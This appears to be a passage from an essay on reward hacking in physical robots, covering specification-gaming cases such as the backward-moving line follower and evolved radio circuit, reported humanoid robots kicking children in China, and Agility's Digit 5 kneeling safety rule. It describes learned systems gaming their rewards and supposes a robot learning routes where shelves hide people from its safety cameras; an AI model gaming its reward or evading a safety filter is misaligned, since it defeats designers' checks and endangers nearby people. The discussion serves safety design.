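| Disabled gripper (Ecarlat and colleagues, 2015) | Published, unclear if physical | Handling objects in many different ways | Hit a box so that it forced the gripper open | None listed |
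| Oscillator (Bird and Layzell, 2002) | Published, physical circuit | An oscillating signal | Picked up radio signals from nearby computers | None listed |
| Robot vacuum (Smingleigh, undated) | Anecdote, physical robot | Speed without bumper hits | Drove backwards | None listed |

The two most famous robot cases, the hand that only appeared to grasp and the arm that flipped the block, both happened in simulation. A physical robot might not have learned the same exploit, although the mistake in the reward would have been the same.

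Retellings also describe the reward differently. Krakovna and colleagues describe the block-stacking reward as the height of the red block's bottom face, while the catalogue describes a threshold that this height had to pass. According to a comment under the LessWrong version of *Specification gaming*, the agent received a fixed bonus for grasping the brick if the brick's bottom face was more than 3 cm up.

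The best exploit depends on whether the reward rises with height or is a fixed bonus. Suppose both blocks have height b. The red block's bottom face is at height b when the block is stacked correctly, and also when it is flipped over on the table. The face is at 2b when the block is flipped and placed on the blue block, so a reward that rose with height would be largest for the upside-down stack. With a fixed bonus, flipping the block on the table already earns the full amount, so the arm had nothing more to gain from this term.

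Krakovna and colleagues propose also requiring that the red block's top face be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. That is enough for a block, but moving a person's arm can go wrong in more ways. A robot rewarded for raising the underside of someone's forearm so that it could wash there might twist the arm over instead of lifting it. Adding the arm's orientation to the goal would remove that exploit, but the robot would still need limits on force and on how far it may move the shoulder.

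The block-pushing case is an even closer parallel to bathing, because its reward specified where the block should end up but not what the robot arm was allowed to move. Similarly, a reward for bringing a washcloth closer to a person's skin rises whether the robot moves the cloth to the person's arm or drags the person's arm to the cloth.

Contact sensors can also register contact that isn't happening, the opposite of the error with the vacuum's bumpers. The catalogue describes a simulated task in which an agent had to stack two blocks so that one stayed against a sensor on the wall. The agent instead pressed an object against the sensor in a precise way that kept the sensor active after contact had ended, which the catalogue attributes to a bug in the simulator. A bathing robot with a similar fault could receive credit for wiping while its cloth was in the air.

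### What happened on physical hardware

Vamplew's line follower, a Lego Mindstorms robot, is the catalogue's clearest published case of a physical robot learning an exploit. It could only turn left, turn right or move forward, and it earned reward for staying on the track. Following the track around a curve risked leaving it, so the robot learned to stay on a straight section by alternating left and right turns, which moved it backwards.

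One repair would be to reward progress instead of position, for example by adding 1 for each centimetre forward along the track and subtracting 1 for each centimetre back. Going back and forth would then earn nothing. The designer had given the robot no reverse action, but it combined the actions it had to move backward. A list of forbidden commands for a bathing robot could fail in the same way. Several permitted movements can combine to push a forearm into someone's torso, so the rule has to apply to the resulting contact.

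Ecarlat and colleagues deliberately switched off the gripper, but the arm still opened it by hitting a box. So a designer who locks a robot's hand to keep it from gripping a patient should check whether pushing against the patient or the bed could move the fingers.

The catalogue's other hardware cases are electronic circuits that an algorithm designed through repeated selection. In one, the algorithm was supposed to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal, but instead made a radio that picked up signals from neighbouring computers. In the other, which Thompson published in 1997, the circuit needed a logic gate that wasn't connected to the rest of it. Thompson's circuit did work, so it is more a surprising solution than a failure to do what the designer wanted.

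These circuits show that exploits also occur on real machines, although many famous ones depend on simulator bugs. Krakovna and colleagues argue that the deeper problem is a false assumption in the specification, and that designers make false assumptions about the real world too. Whoever set up the oscillator task presumably assumed that an oscillating output had to come from the circuit itself.

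Four of the catalogue's entries clearly involve a physical robot or circuit: the line follower, the vacuum and the two evolved circuits. A few other entries don't specify whether the system was physical. Controlled tests of visual rewards in 2026 add at least two more published cases, the arm that opened the wrong drawer and the arm that picked up the wrong object. None of these cases involved a human body.

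The small number of cases doesn't show that such exploits are rare. People submit examples to the catalogue through a form, and Krakovna selects those that are clearly hacks, so a robot that merely learned to wash badly would probably never appear. Physical training is also slow, and engineers tend to stop a robot before it breaks something. Above all, hardly anyone lets a robot learn by trial and error on a person's skin. With so little exposure, the absence of recorded injuries from reward hacking is what one would expect whether the risk per hour is high or low.

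### Robots that kicked children

Robots have struck people, but mostly while performing. On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Urumqi, China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026) reports that he was not seriously hurt and that his parents went to the police. *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), from China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊), adds that the site had no solid barrier and that many children were watching nearby.

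*Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database says that the machine was probably a G1, a humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree, and that the exact cause was not established. According to Kowal's *Robot kopnął dziecko podczas pokazu* (2026), the robot was running a pre-programmed kung-fu routine and the boy was within its reach when it kicked. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT en Español, reports the parents' complaint that staff were controlling the robot. Both accounts could be right, since an operator can start a stored routine by remote control, but neither draws on the robot's own logs.

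A more serious case became widely known that August, nine months after it happened. On 12 November 2025, a Unitree humanoid kicked a five-year-old girl in the face during a kindergarten trip to the science museum in Xiangyang, Hubei province. According to her mother, who described the museum's surveillance footage to 紫牛新闻 (*5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落*, 2026), the robot approached under a staff member's control, took two steps forward, raised a leg and spun while the girl stood still. She lost four baby teeth, two of them during later treatment, and needed three stitches.

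The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and operated the robot wrongly, and that the robot was in a training and rehearsal phase, not giving a scheduled public show. The mother replied that there had been no barrier, no warning line and no one assigned to watch the children. She said the family had repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications, the training records, the robot's operating logs and an investigation report, and had received none.

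The company that ran the show settled with the family in August 2026 without disclosing the terms. When a reporter asked whether anyone had modified the robot's software, the company said only that it provided operating services, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应：已与家属达成和解* (2026). The museum's explanation is plausible, but the museum had a reason to prefer it, because operator error raises fewer questions about the machine it still exhibits.

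Other reports give even less detail about how the robots were controlled. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026) describes a dancing robot whose arm struck a child's face in a shopping mall. In OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025), a robot that was copying a person's movements kicked an engineer. NDTV reports that a robot at a school sports day in Xinjiang tripped, fell and began throwing kung-fu kicks on the ground. NDTV says the crowd had confused the robot, but a simpler explanation is that its routine kept running after the fall.

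### Why a kick is not evidence of reward hacking

To classify any of these events as reward hacking, an investigator would have to show that a learned policy produced the movement, that the result increased the policy's reward, and that the designer didn't want that result. News reports usually establish only the last. The manufacturer, the operator and whoever modified the software could supply the rest, but all of them may face claims for damages.

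A robot may also have several layers of control. An operator may press a button to start a stored sequence of poses, which a learned controller turns into motor commands while keeping the robot upright. Engineers often train that controller in simulation, with a reward for matching a recorded movement. If the Urumqi robot worked this way, its reward would have risen as its kick came closer to the recorded one, wherever the boy stood, and would have fallen only if hitting him disturbed its movement or balance. That reward would have left people out, but the robot would not have exploited it, because the designer wanted the robot to reproduce the recorded kick.

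Incident databases can make the cause look clearer than it is. The OECD runs a monitor that uses AI to summarise news reports. The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the Xiangyang injury to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", although the museum blamed the operator. The monitor's summary of the Shaanxi case mentions an "AI malfunction", but nothing malfunctioned if the robot had no system for detecting people and simply performed its dance.

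Better records would help explain such incidents. After the Urumqi kick, a Hong Kong lawmaker asked whether the government would require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. TVB News reports that the responsible minister said the government would monitor developments closely and act as necessary, but needed to analyse which areas to regulate. Investigators could use an operating log to tell whether a robot was following a remote-control command or a stored routine. To identify reward hacking, they would also need the reward function and the training history, which may exist only on the developer's computers.

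The reports don't give a rate either, because none of them includes the number of shows. China Newsweek says Chinese media reported several injuries to children and older people at robot shows in 2026 alone. It also cites an estimate that China's robot rental market would grow from about 1 billion yuan in 2025 to more than 10 billion in 2026. If the number of shows also grew tenfold, injuries could rise sharply even as each show became safer.

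News coverage is also biased towards contact that hurts. Both kicks were unconsented and caused injury, but a robot that brushes against an unwilling spectator without hurting him won't make the news. Some harm involves no contact. In the same debate, Hong Kong lawmakers mentioned an older woman in Macao who went to hospital after a robot startled her.

Fixing these problems does not require a better reward. Huang Nan, who manages robot shows at an amusement park, told China Newsweek that his staff clear the crowd before any large movement and that every show has a safety attendant as well as an operator. He said the industry has no common standard, so such precautions depend on each operator's goodwill. A robot could enforce some of these precautions itself by not starting a kick while anyone is within reach.

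### A humanoid that kneels when someone approaches

Agility Robotics, an American company whose humanoids work at sites run by Amazon and Toyota, built a rule of this kind into Digit 5, introduced in September 2026. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* that the robot continuously uses cameras and other sensors to check for people. Depending on what it detects, it moves out of the way, stops, or lowers itself into a seated position. In the company's video, it drops to its knees when a person comes around a corner.

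This works like a runtime filter, in that the robot interrupts its task when a person is near, however much the task is worth. Kneeling brings the robot's weight close to the floor, so it can stop with less risk of falling on someone. But kneeling takes time, so the robot has to detect the person early, and a sudden drop might startle someone.

Kneeling whenever someone walks past reduces the time a robot can work. Suppose people walk past 20 times an hour, and kneeling, waiting and getting up again take 30 seconds. A robot that knelt every time would lose ten minutes an hour, or a sixth of its working time. If it needed to kneel for only four of the 20 people and could stand still for five seconds for each of the others, it would lose 200 seconds, or about 6%. In a busy aisle where someone passes every 30 seconds, the robot that always knelt would never get back to work. These numbers are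 invented, but they illustrate why Agility uses several responses instead of one.

The lost time also gives the customer a reason to weaken the rule. A warehouse manager who sees the robot kneeling too often may ask for a shorter detection distance. Like a low penalty weight, that would trade safety for output, but the manager would make the trade after the robot was installed. The robot's training could create a similar pressure. If a policy earned reward for each box it moved and the filter stopped it whenever the cameras saw a person, it could learn to take routes where shelves block the cameras' view. Nobody has reported this of Digit 5, but it would be the same kind of exploit as the vacuum's, and designers can guard against it by testing the robot with people whose positions they track independently.

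A video of one successful stop doesn't show how often the system fails to detect someone. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, says more generally that humanoid demonstrations show what a robot can do in ideal conditions, but not how it handles rare, confusing ones. He also reports that safety standards for humanoids working without fences are not ready.

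Kneeling is a good default for a robot near a stranger in a warehouse, because the robot has no permission to touch her and no need to. But a robot meant to bathe a patient in bed would detect her, kneel and stay there without washing her. A care robot could still use the rule for everyone except the person it is bathing. If a visitor came too close, it would lower the patient's arm and move its own arms clear of her before kneeling.
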